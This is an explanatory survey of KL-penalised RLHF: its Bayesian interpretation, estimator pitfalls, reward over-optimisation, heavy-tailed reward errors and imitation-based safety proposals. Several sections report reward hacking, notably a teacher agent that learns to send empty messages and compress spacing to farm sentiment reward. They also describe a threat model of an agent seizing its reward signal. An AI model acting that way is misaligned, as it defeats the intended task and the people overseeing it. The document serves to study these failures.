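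When a model is trained for a long time with no penalty, the starting model still influences which solutions it finds first, but is no longer part of the objective. The finished policy is a posterior only in the sense that almost any policy is, so the Bayesian argument gives no reason to expect a predictor rather than a system that pursues reward. Determining which one training produced requires tests of the model itself, such as those that compared o3 checkpoints with different beliefs about their grader.

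## Does training reach the distribution that the formula describes?

The formula for π* gives the best of all possible distributions, but training can only adjust the weights of one network. Training can miss π* because no setting of the weights produces it (the representation gap). It can also fail to find the best setting that exists (the optimisation gap). Dymetman separates the two gaps and studies both in models small enough to calculate exactly.

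### Why the filtered model can be out of reach

A next-token model can easily memorise one correct answer, since it only has to make one particular token very likely at each position. Matching the filtered model is harder because the network has to compute how likely every unfinished reply is to pass the check.

Suppose each prompt is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long, and a reply passes if it states the smaller prime. Checking a reply takes one division. A reference model that writes random digits has a nonzero chance of passing, so the filtered model exists, and it always gives the right answer. To match it, a network would have to factorise each number as it wrote. Memorising the answers to a few prompts wouldn't help with new ones.

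Dymetman cites proofs that, for some reference models and simple checks, no next-token model can match the filtered model. Researchers suspect this is true even when the check looks for one particular word. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model may be unable to represent the posterior.

### An experiment with 27 sequences

In Dymetman's experiment, a sequence has three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. It passes if the first token equals the last, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences pass. The reference model conditions each token on all the earlier ones, and about 35% of its samples pass. The policy being trained conditions each token only on the previous one. Its last token therefore can't depend directly on the first, so the policy can't represent the filtered model.

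Dymetman maximised J by gradient ascent for several values of β, computing every average over all 27 sequences to avoid sampling noise. The entropy in the table measures variety, from 0 for a policy that always gives one sequence to 3.3 nats when all 27 are equally likely. The filtered model's entropy is about 2.0 nats.

| β | Entropy, in nats | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | (0,0,0) 37%; the rest spread widely |
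| 0.2 | 1.10 | (0,0,0) 63%; (1,1,1) 20%; (2,2,2) 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | (0,0,0) 97%; no other sequence above 2% |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | (0,0,0) 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | (0,0,0) 99.6% |

As β fell, the pass rate rose to almost 100%, but the policy ended up far from the filtered model. The total variation distance between them (the share of probability that would have to move to make them match) fell at first, as probability left the failing sequences, then climbed to about 0.67. The forward KL, from the filtered model to the policy, rose throughout and reached 6.3 nats. The same family contains much closer policies, including one with a forward KL of 1.0 nats and another with a total variation distance of 0.37. Eight randomly generated reference models all gave the same pattern.

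But the closer policies are not better at the task. The one with the lowest forward KL passes only 39% of the time, hardly more than the reference model. The other passes at least 63% of the time, because a policy's failure rate can't exceed its total variation distance from a model that never fails. When β is small, J depends mainly on the pass rate, so maximizing J reduces variety if the network can't combine it with a high pass rate.

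The restricted family explains only part of the collapse that Dymetman attributes to it. If a policy's last token depends only on the middle token and the policy always passes, each middle token must always lead to the same last token. Such a policy can produce at most three of the nine passing sequences. For example, it could copy each token and produce (0,0,0), (1,1,1) and (2,2,2) in their original proportions. Dymetman's figures imply that these three together have about 18% of the reference model's probability, and (0,0,0) alone about 12%. The KL divergence from the reference model is therefore 1.7 nats for the policy that produces all three and 2.2 nats for one that always produces (0,0,0). Both policies always pass, so J is higher for the more varied one at every β, and the fall from three sequences to one is a failure of optimisation.

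A variant of the experiment supports this reading. Dymetman gave the policy both earlier tokens as input, so that it could represent the filtered model exactly, and gradient ascent still collapsed when β was small. Early in training, raising the pass rate improves J so steeply that the policy moves quickly towards a single passing sequence before it gets near the target. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. The outcome therefore depends on the path training takes, which the formula doesn't describe.

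### How far PPO and GRPO fall short

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) measured the shortfall in real language models in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They drew 10,000 replies per prompt from the reference model and weighted each by exp(r(y)/β). The weighted averages give the target distribution's reward and KL divergence without any training. They repeated this for values of β from 0.01 to 10 to trace the highest reward possible at each KL divergence.

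They did this for a 1-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for safety. PPO and GRPO stayed well below the limit at every divergence tested, even with the best settings from an extensive search. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N replies from the unchanged reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the limit throughout.

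At equal KL divergence from the reference model, a policy's shortfall in reward is exactly β times its divergence from the target. The gap between the curves therefore directly measures how poorly PPO and GRPO approximated the posterior. Best-of-N avoids both the representation gap and the optimisation gap because it doesn't change the network, so we can't tell from the comparison which of the two held back the trained models.

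### Estimating the penalty from samples

Training code can't sum over every possible reply, so it estimates the KL divergence from the replies the model generates. The simplest estimator, K1, is log(π(y)/π0(y)). Another, K3, is ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π0(y)/π(y). Both average to the true KL divergence, and many developers prefer K3 because it usually varies less from sample to sample.

An estimator of the KL penalty can have the right average and still push the model in the wrong direction. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this mistake in a number of open-source projects and papers. A change in the weights affects the average penalty by changing both the estimate for each reply and how often the model gives that reply. Subtracting the estimate from the reward accounts only for the change in frequency, while adding it to the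 loss and using automatic differentiation accounts only for the change in the estimate.

For K1, the changes in the estimate average to zero because the model's probabilities must sum to one. Subtracting K1 from the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while adding it to the loss contributes only noise.

We can work out the effects for the reference model that is courteous 20% of the time. In the table, the pull is how fast the penalty appears to rise as the tuned model becomes more courteous. A positive pull moves the tuned model back towards the reference model, and a negative pull moves it further away. The last column gives the results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025).

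| Estimator and placement | Pull at 50% courteous | Pull at 95% courteous | Training of language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (correct) | 1.39 | 4.33 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | 0.19 | −11.5 | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | 1.20 | 15.8 | Stable |

When 95% of its replies are courteous, the tuned model gives the curt reply only a sixteenth as often as the reference model does. K3 is then 12.2 for a curt reply and 0.8 for a courteous one. Subtracting K3 from the reward therefore penalizes the curt reply more, even though the model should be giving it more often.

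Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with β from 0.05 to 1. K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β. K3 in the loss, the usual choice with GRPO, was stable but worse than K1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, switching to K1 in the reward gave average relative gains on mathematics tests of 6% for Qwen and 16% for Llama. On college science questions, the gains were 19% for Qwen and 4% for Llama.

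Shah and colleagues also show that using the K3 estimator in the loss gives the gradient of the forward KL at each token. This fits GX-Chen and colleagues' suspicion that GRPO reversed the direction of the KL penalty by accident. Training with this setup would not converge to π*, even in principle.

Large training runs often learn from replies that a slightly older version of the model generated, and then none of the four setups gives the correct gradient. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights that would correct for the older replies and identifies an error in how GRPO weights its KL term. Even so, in Shah and colleagues' tests with older replies, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both steadied training that was unstable without a penalty, so a penalty can be useful in practice even if it doesn't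 lead to the posterior.

### A stronger penalty still loses part of the range

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its score on the 2024 AIME peaked. They then continued training from that checkpoint, which also served as the reference model, with β between 0.001 and 1. The score eventually fell when β was 0.1 or lower, and held steady without improving when β was 1. After 100 steps, a larger β had drastically reduced the reverse KL relative to runs with a smaller β, but had reduced the forward KL much less.

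Reverse and forward KL can differ greatly when the tuned model rarely does something that the reference model does often. Suppose the reference model uses two methods equally often, and the tuned model almost stops using one of them. The reverse KL never exceeds 0.69 nats, however rare that method becomes, but the forward KL rises from 1.6 nats when the method's share is 1% to 6.2 nats when its share is one in a million.

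Huang and colleagues conclude that the reverse KL lets a model collapse onto a few patterns, but their measurements don't fully establish this. The forward KL also rises when a model stops giving wrong answers, which is the purpose of the training. In addition, the loss in their main runs used K3, which follows the forward KL at each token, so any collapse can't be due only to the reverse KL. But K3 corrects the model only on partial answers that the tuned model writes, so it can't restore the later steps of a method that the model no longer starts. A different estimator, which they describe as having an unbiased gradient, gave the same pattern of scores.

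If the reference model passes a check half the time, raising β from 0.1 to 1 reduces the exact target's reverse KL from 0.69 to 0.11 and its forward KL from 4.3 to 0.12. The forward KL should therefore fall faster than the reverse KL, but Huang and colleagues saw it fall more slowly, so their runs were probably not close to the targets for their values of β.

Their remedy is to add a correct answer from the reference model to each group of training samples and train a mixture of the two models. This raised the average score on three mathematics tests from 40.6 to 45.8.

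### The square-root pattern

Korbak and colleagues leave open why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) observed this relationship in models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their β was only 0.001, and they suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary. At that setting, the target distribution multiplies the odds of one reply over another by exp(1000) for each point of reward by which it scores higher. The pattern therefore describes models that were moving toward the target but remained far from it throughout training.

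Bai and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because, for small changes to a policy, reward changes in proportion to the size of the change, while KL divergence grows with its square. For example, raising courtesy from 20% to 22% instead of 21% doubles the gain in reward but roughly quadruples the divergence. This explanation doesn't involve the target. They also speculate that RLHF only concentrates the model on some of its existing behaviours while the pattern holds, and teaches new skills when it breaks down.

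Later work explains the pattern as an upper limit. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves such a limit when extreme rewards are about as rare under the reference model as in a normal distribution. For exactly normal rewards, the limit follows from the identity between J and the posterior. No policy can have a J above β log Z, which for rewards with mean m and standard deviation σ equals m + σ²/(2β). A policy with KL divergence K therefore has an average reward of at most

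m + βK + σ²/(2β).

This holds for every β, and the limit is tightest at β = σ/√(2K), where it equals m + σ√(2K). The limit applies at every stage of training, whatever algorithm and penalty the developers use. It covers new skills as well as old ones, so a square-root curve isn't good evidence that a model is only selecting existing behaviour.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) compares tuning to picking the best of many independent draws from a normal distribution. The paper adds a second limit, set by the amount of human feedback. With M comparisons, the gain in true reward can grow only about as fast as the square root of log M, however far the policy moves. The experimental results fit this well, but they come from reweighting or selecting replies from a fixed model, not from training a policy.

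Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that they disprove the square-root pattern, because the target's exact gain in reward is β times the sum of the forward and reverse KL. In the four-reply example at β = 1, this is 0.19 + 0.24 = 0.43. But their formula reduces to σ√(2K) for normal rewards, and is close to σ√(2K) for other rewards when the penalty is strong. The four-reply example departs from the pattern as the penalty weakens, because reply D has a much higher reward than we would expect from a normal distribution. The square-root formula gives a gain of 0.39 at β = 1, slightly below the true 0.43, and 1.66 at β = 0.25, where the true gain is 2.45.

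The Bayesian identity can therefore explain the square-root ceiling, but not why training runs that stay below it should follow the same pattern.

### What "approximate posterior" can mean

In the strongest sense, a tuned model is an approximate posterior if its divergence from the target, KL(π, π*), is small. This divergence equals log Z − J(π)/β, so developers can estimate it by sampling from both the reference model and the tuned model. The estimate is practical when β is moderate. When β is small, a few very rare replies dominate Z, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that their estimators converge slowly.

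When β is small, a policy can come close to maximizing J and still be far from the target. A policy whose J is 0.01 below the maximum is 0.01 nats from the target at β = 1, but 10 nats from it at β = 0.001. Even a policy within one nat of the target can miss much of its range. For example, a model that gives zero probability to outputs holding half of the target's probability, and keeps the rest in proportion, is only 0.69 nats away.

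People may also mean that the tuned model is the closest one to the target that its network can represent. Variational inference aims for this, but the optimiser has to find that model, and in the 27-sequence experiment it didn't. More loosely still, the phrase may mean only that training started at the reference model and increased J. That fits most RLHF runs, but the tuned model may then lack properties of the exact posterior, such as keeping the reference model's proportions among equally good replies.

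## Does a small KL distance keep a model's behaviour close to the reference model's?

A KL divergence of a few nats allows a large change in behaviour. This weakens one reason the Bayesian description is reassuring, which is that a small update seems to leave a model much as it was. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers conditioning a predictor the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models.

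### What 10 nats allow

Making a behaviour certain requires a KL distance of −log p nats, where p is the behaviour's probability under the reference model. So 10 nats are enough for something the reference model does once in about 22,000 samples, and 20 nats are enough for something it does once in about 485 million.

For a given KL limit, a model can adopt behaviours that are much rarer under the reference model if it shows them only some of the time. By the formula for raising a pass rate from p to μ, a limit of 10 nats lets a model show a one-in-a-million behaviour in 76% of its texts, and a one-in-a-trillion behaviour in 39%. The limit guarantees that a behaviour stays below 1% only if its reference probability is less than about 10^−437. With a strong penalty and bounded rewards, the exact target distribution keeps rare behaviours less common than this, but a low KL divergence alone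 doesn't guarantee that.

The 10 nats are the total for a whole text, and nearly all of them can come from its start. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their context, so once a text has taken an unusual turn, the reference model also assigns high probability to more of the same, and further tokens add almost nothing to the total. Ten nats average 0.04 per token over 256 tokens but only 0.001 over 10,000, although the behaviour may be just as strange. A low average per token is therefore poor evidence that a long text is normal.

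### An imitator and the people it imitates

Developers usually care less about the reference model than about the people whose text it learned to predict. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a model can be close to an imitator of those people without being close to the people themselves.

To be sure that the tuned model won't do what people never would, we need KL(tuned, people) to be small. This doesn't follow from KL(people, reference) and KL(tuned, reference) both being small. Training on human text makes the first of these small, which means that the reference model gives a reasonable probability to whatever people do, and the KL penalty keeps the second small.

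A tuned model can be far from human behaviour in KL even when it matches a reference model that is close to human behaviour. Suppose the reference model takes a certain action once in 1,000 times, people never take it, and the two otherwise behave the same. If tuning changes nothing, KL(tuned, reference) is zero and KL(people, reference) is 0.001, but KL(tuned, people) is infinite. Tuning could also make the model always take the action, with a KL(tuned, reference) of only 6.9 nats.

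A good imitator should give such actions some probability, because in an unfamiliar situation it has no examples of what people do and little basis for ruling actions out. Reinforcement learning can then make any action that wasn't ruled out more likely.

### A theorem about unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues prove a result about an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction. This method gives every program that could be producing the demonstrators' actions a prior weight of 2^(−length in bits), then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as more actions come in. The tuned agent maximises a utility function U, such as its total reward, under a limit on its KL divergence from the imitator.

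Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x, so that simple things have a low K. Suppose an event E happens for the first time. Theorem 1 states that for any value v below the best achievable utility, some policy gets more than v while its KL divergence from the imitator, from that moment on, is less than

[d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)] / log 2.

Here ξ is the imitator's probability for the history so far, and d is a constant that covers the code for searching through possible plans. Neither the amount of human data nor the length of the agent's remaining life appears in the bound.

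The proof pairs each program in the imitator's mixture with an altered copy that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy with utility above v and follows it. The alteration adds a fixed number of bits, Δ (the sum in the brackets), so the copy's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. The two programs make the same predictions until E happens, so earlier data can't change the ratio of their weights. Since this is true of every program in the mixture, the altered copies together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.

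When E happens, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking policy's actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the policy itself gives them. Switching to that policy costs at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. (The published bound divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which makes it looser but still valid.)

A patient agent could imitate people until something simple and new happens, and then stop imitating them. More data makes simple new events rarer, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

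The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues assume it is, giving the example of an agent that maximises its reward by taking control of the reward signal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective about outcomes provably causes catastrophe, while random behaviour is safe. Imitation without optimisation may be much safer. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten human survival.

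The size of Δ also matters. Even 100 bytes of added code would correspond to 555 nats, far more than the 10 or 20 in the paper's experiment. But the theorem covers an agent's whole lifetime, and an agent that accumulates 10 nats every 256 tokens reaches 555 nats in about 14,200 tokens. Cohen and colleagues concede that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They argue that a failure in this model should worry anyone whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded.

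### The silent teacher

Their experiment tests part of this argument on a real language model. The agent plays a teacher in a conversation, and the pretrained model Mixtral-8x7B plays the student. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gives the agent a reward between 0 and 1, with higher rewards for more cheerful replies. Each episode lasts 256 tokens. Mixtral is also the reference model for the teacher's lines, and the agent adjusts its token probabilities through a single trainable layer.

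The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty. Once the agent found a strategy with high reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a limit into the network that kept the agent's total KL distance to at most 10 or 20 nats per episode. They did three runs with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned much less than in the others.

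With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, and the classifier gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. Rewards add up over an episode, so many empty exchanges can give a higher total reward than a few cheerful ones. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. A limit of 10 nats was too small for it to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but it still used most of the 10 nats to make empty replies more likely. In both cases, most of the KL distance built up in the first few replies.

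GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows which teacher it preferred and how often.

| Teachers compared | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model and 10-nat agent | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
| Reference model and 20-nat agent | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

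Cohen and colleagues also doubled the episode length and trained the agents further with the same total budget, which halved the number of nats available per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the longer conversations might be expected to look more normal. They conclude that developers should consider the total KL divergence of a text, not the average per token.

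They doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent is further from human behaviour than from the model of human behaviour. But this is a guess. Scraped text may contain many damaged transcripts with empty turns, so some of the silence may already have been in the data.

The paper also notes that Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator, and that both it and the training process are too weak to show the failure in the theorem. The experiment supports the claim that tuning can amplify simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out. It doesn't support the claim that policies with near-maximal reward are simple, because silence is simple whatever its reward and happened to receive a high reward here.

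### How far can a learned reward be pushed?

The teacher's reward was crude, but rewards fitted to human preferences can also fail when a model is optimised hard against them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in a classic paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements. They then optimised language models against a proxy and recorded the gold reward.

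The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and constants a and b that depend on the proxy, the gold reward followed

- d(a − b d) for best-of-N sampling, and
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The best-of-N formula, fitted to results for up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted the result for 60,000. Even picking the best of 60,000 samples gives a KL distance of only about 10 nats from the reference model.

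If a proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward would keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers were better may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping.

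Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling to reach the same reward, so the researchers warn against using KL to compare how hard two methods have optimised. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting reward, while small, well-targeted changes can alter its behaviour substantially. The researchers also found that, for a given KL divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward, so it acted like early stopping. They caution that this may depend on their training settings.

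One of Gao and colleagues' findings fits the Bayesian description. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also similar. They suggest that if RLHF is inference from a prior, a larger model may simply be a more accurate prior.

DPO and related methods deteriorate similarly, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to their win rates. Aouad and colleagues give a rule for choosing the limit, in which the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By this rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, justifies only about 6.2 more nats.

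Retraining the reward model on new feedback helps, but each further round helps less. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same KL distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b d log k to the gold reward, so each doubling of the rounds adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time. It also describes reward models that generate reasoning before giving a judgement. These do better on validation tests, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses when a policy is optimised against them.

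### Heavy-tailed reward errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can get an enormous measured reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model if rewards under that model have a heavy tail. A tail is heavy when the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

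Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives one useless reply a reward of t, and the reference model produces that reply with probability 1/t³. A policy that gives the reply with probability 10/t, and otherwise copies the reference model, gains about 10 in average reward. The table shows this policy's KL distance from the reference model.

| Reward of the useless reply | Reference probability | Tuned probability | KL from reference, in nats |
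|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 10^−9 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−18 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

In the last row, all but one reply in 100,000 comes from the unchanged reference model, so users get essentially no benefit from the higher measured reward. If the reward distribution has a heavy enough tail, a policy's average reward can be arbitrarily high while its KL divergence approaches zero.

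The Bayesian formula also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because the average of exp(r/β) is then infinite for every β, so Z is infinite and the target distribution doesn't exist. Conditioning on a high reward doesn't help either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, conditioning on reward above a rising threshold eventually yields outputs of only average quality, because it selects for large errors.

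Light-tailed errors are less dangerous. If they are also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true quality of the best policy without limit. This result can fail without independence. Kwa and colleagues construct a case where the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but are largest for mediocre outputs, so selecting for high reward gives mediocre outputs. They suspect that such dependence explains why true reward fell in the earlier experiments.

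Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B gave to 16,000 texts written by Llama-7B-chat looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore seems unlikely with these reward models, and developers can rule it out by using a bounded reward. However, bounding the reward can cause other problems. A trading agent with a bounded reward, for instance, would have no reason to avoid enormous losses. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

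### Would another penalty do better?

The KL penalty's one strict guarantee is that any action impossible under the reference model stays impossible under a policy with a finite KL divergence from it. Some other measures don't guarantee this. For example, a 1% limit on total variation distance would allow a policy to move 1% of its probability to an action that the reference model never takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those optimal for the flawed utility function, even if the reference model is perfectly trustworthy. However, language models seldom give an action a probability of exactly zero, so in practice a small KL divergence mostly limits how likely an action can become rather than ruling it out.

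Dropping the reference model from the objective can also be worse than keeping it. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested methods that reward varied output without measuring distance from a reference. On Pythia models, these methods over-optimised and failed to beat the fine-tuned starting model even at cautious settings, while training with a KL penalty remained stable.

Some measures are stricter than the KL divergence. Because the KL divergence averages logarithms, huge ratios between π(y) and π0(y) count for little when they are rare. The Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio before taking the logarithm. For the million-point reply in the table, it is 18.4 nats, while the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence of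 order above 1 keeps the reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In the paper's experiments, higher orders also kept the proxy reward closer to the gold reward than KL did.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in a reward fitted to a fixed dataset. They change one line of DPO to add a chi-squared penalty. The chi-squared divergence is the average probability ratio minus 1, without the logarithm used in KL. They prove that the resulting policy competes with the best policy that the data covers well.

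These measures do less to solve the problem the theorem identifies. When tuning makes a behaviour certain with the smallest possible KL divergence, the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's is the same for every output that shows the behaviour, so every Rényi divergence equals the KL divergence. For a behaviour that the reference model shows once in 22,026 samples, they all equal 10 nats. The proof by Cohen and colleagues also limits this ratio for every sequence of actions, so its bound applies to Rényi divergences of every order. A chi-squared penalty is much larger, at 22,025 for the same behaviour, but it still measures distance from the imitator rather than from the people it imitates.

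### A reference model that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference model instead of the penalty. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all the models it considers plausible. Their cautious imitator, from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability.

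Suppose a person can take one of two actions, and three plausible models of that person assign the first action probabilities of 30%, 20% and 0%, and the second 70%, 80% and 100%. The cautious imitator never takes the first action, takes the second 70% of the time, and asks for help the other 30%. An ordinary imitator that weights the models equally would take the first action about 17% of the time.

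If one of the plausible models is correct, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on the first also limits the second. Such a limit prevents the policy from doing anything the person would never do. The correct model remains among the plausible ones with high probability if the threshold for plausibility is low enough and that model was among the imitator's initial models. The imitator also asks for help less often over time.

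No one can yet build this imitator, because its ideal form has to compare all possible programs and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation. Existing language models learn a single set of predictions and don't record which alternatives remain plausible. Developers could train several models and use the lowest probability any of them assigns, but the guarantee would fail if all the models shared a mistake. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse that approach where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility. Their scheme also needs people available to answer questions, and they expect it to limit how far an agent can surpass humans.

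A commenter on the forum post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests a test that takes less computation: checking whether a text looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole. The silent teacher's later tokens were individually unremarkable, but a summary of the conversation would have looked odd. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, instead change the agent's beliefs about reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers a large negative reward possible. Once it has seen consistently high rewards, it avoids novel schemes because they might bring the negative one.
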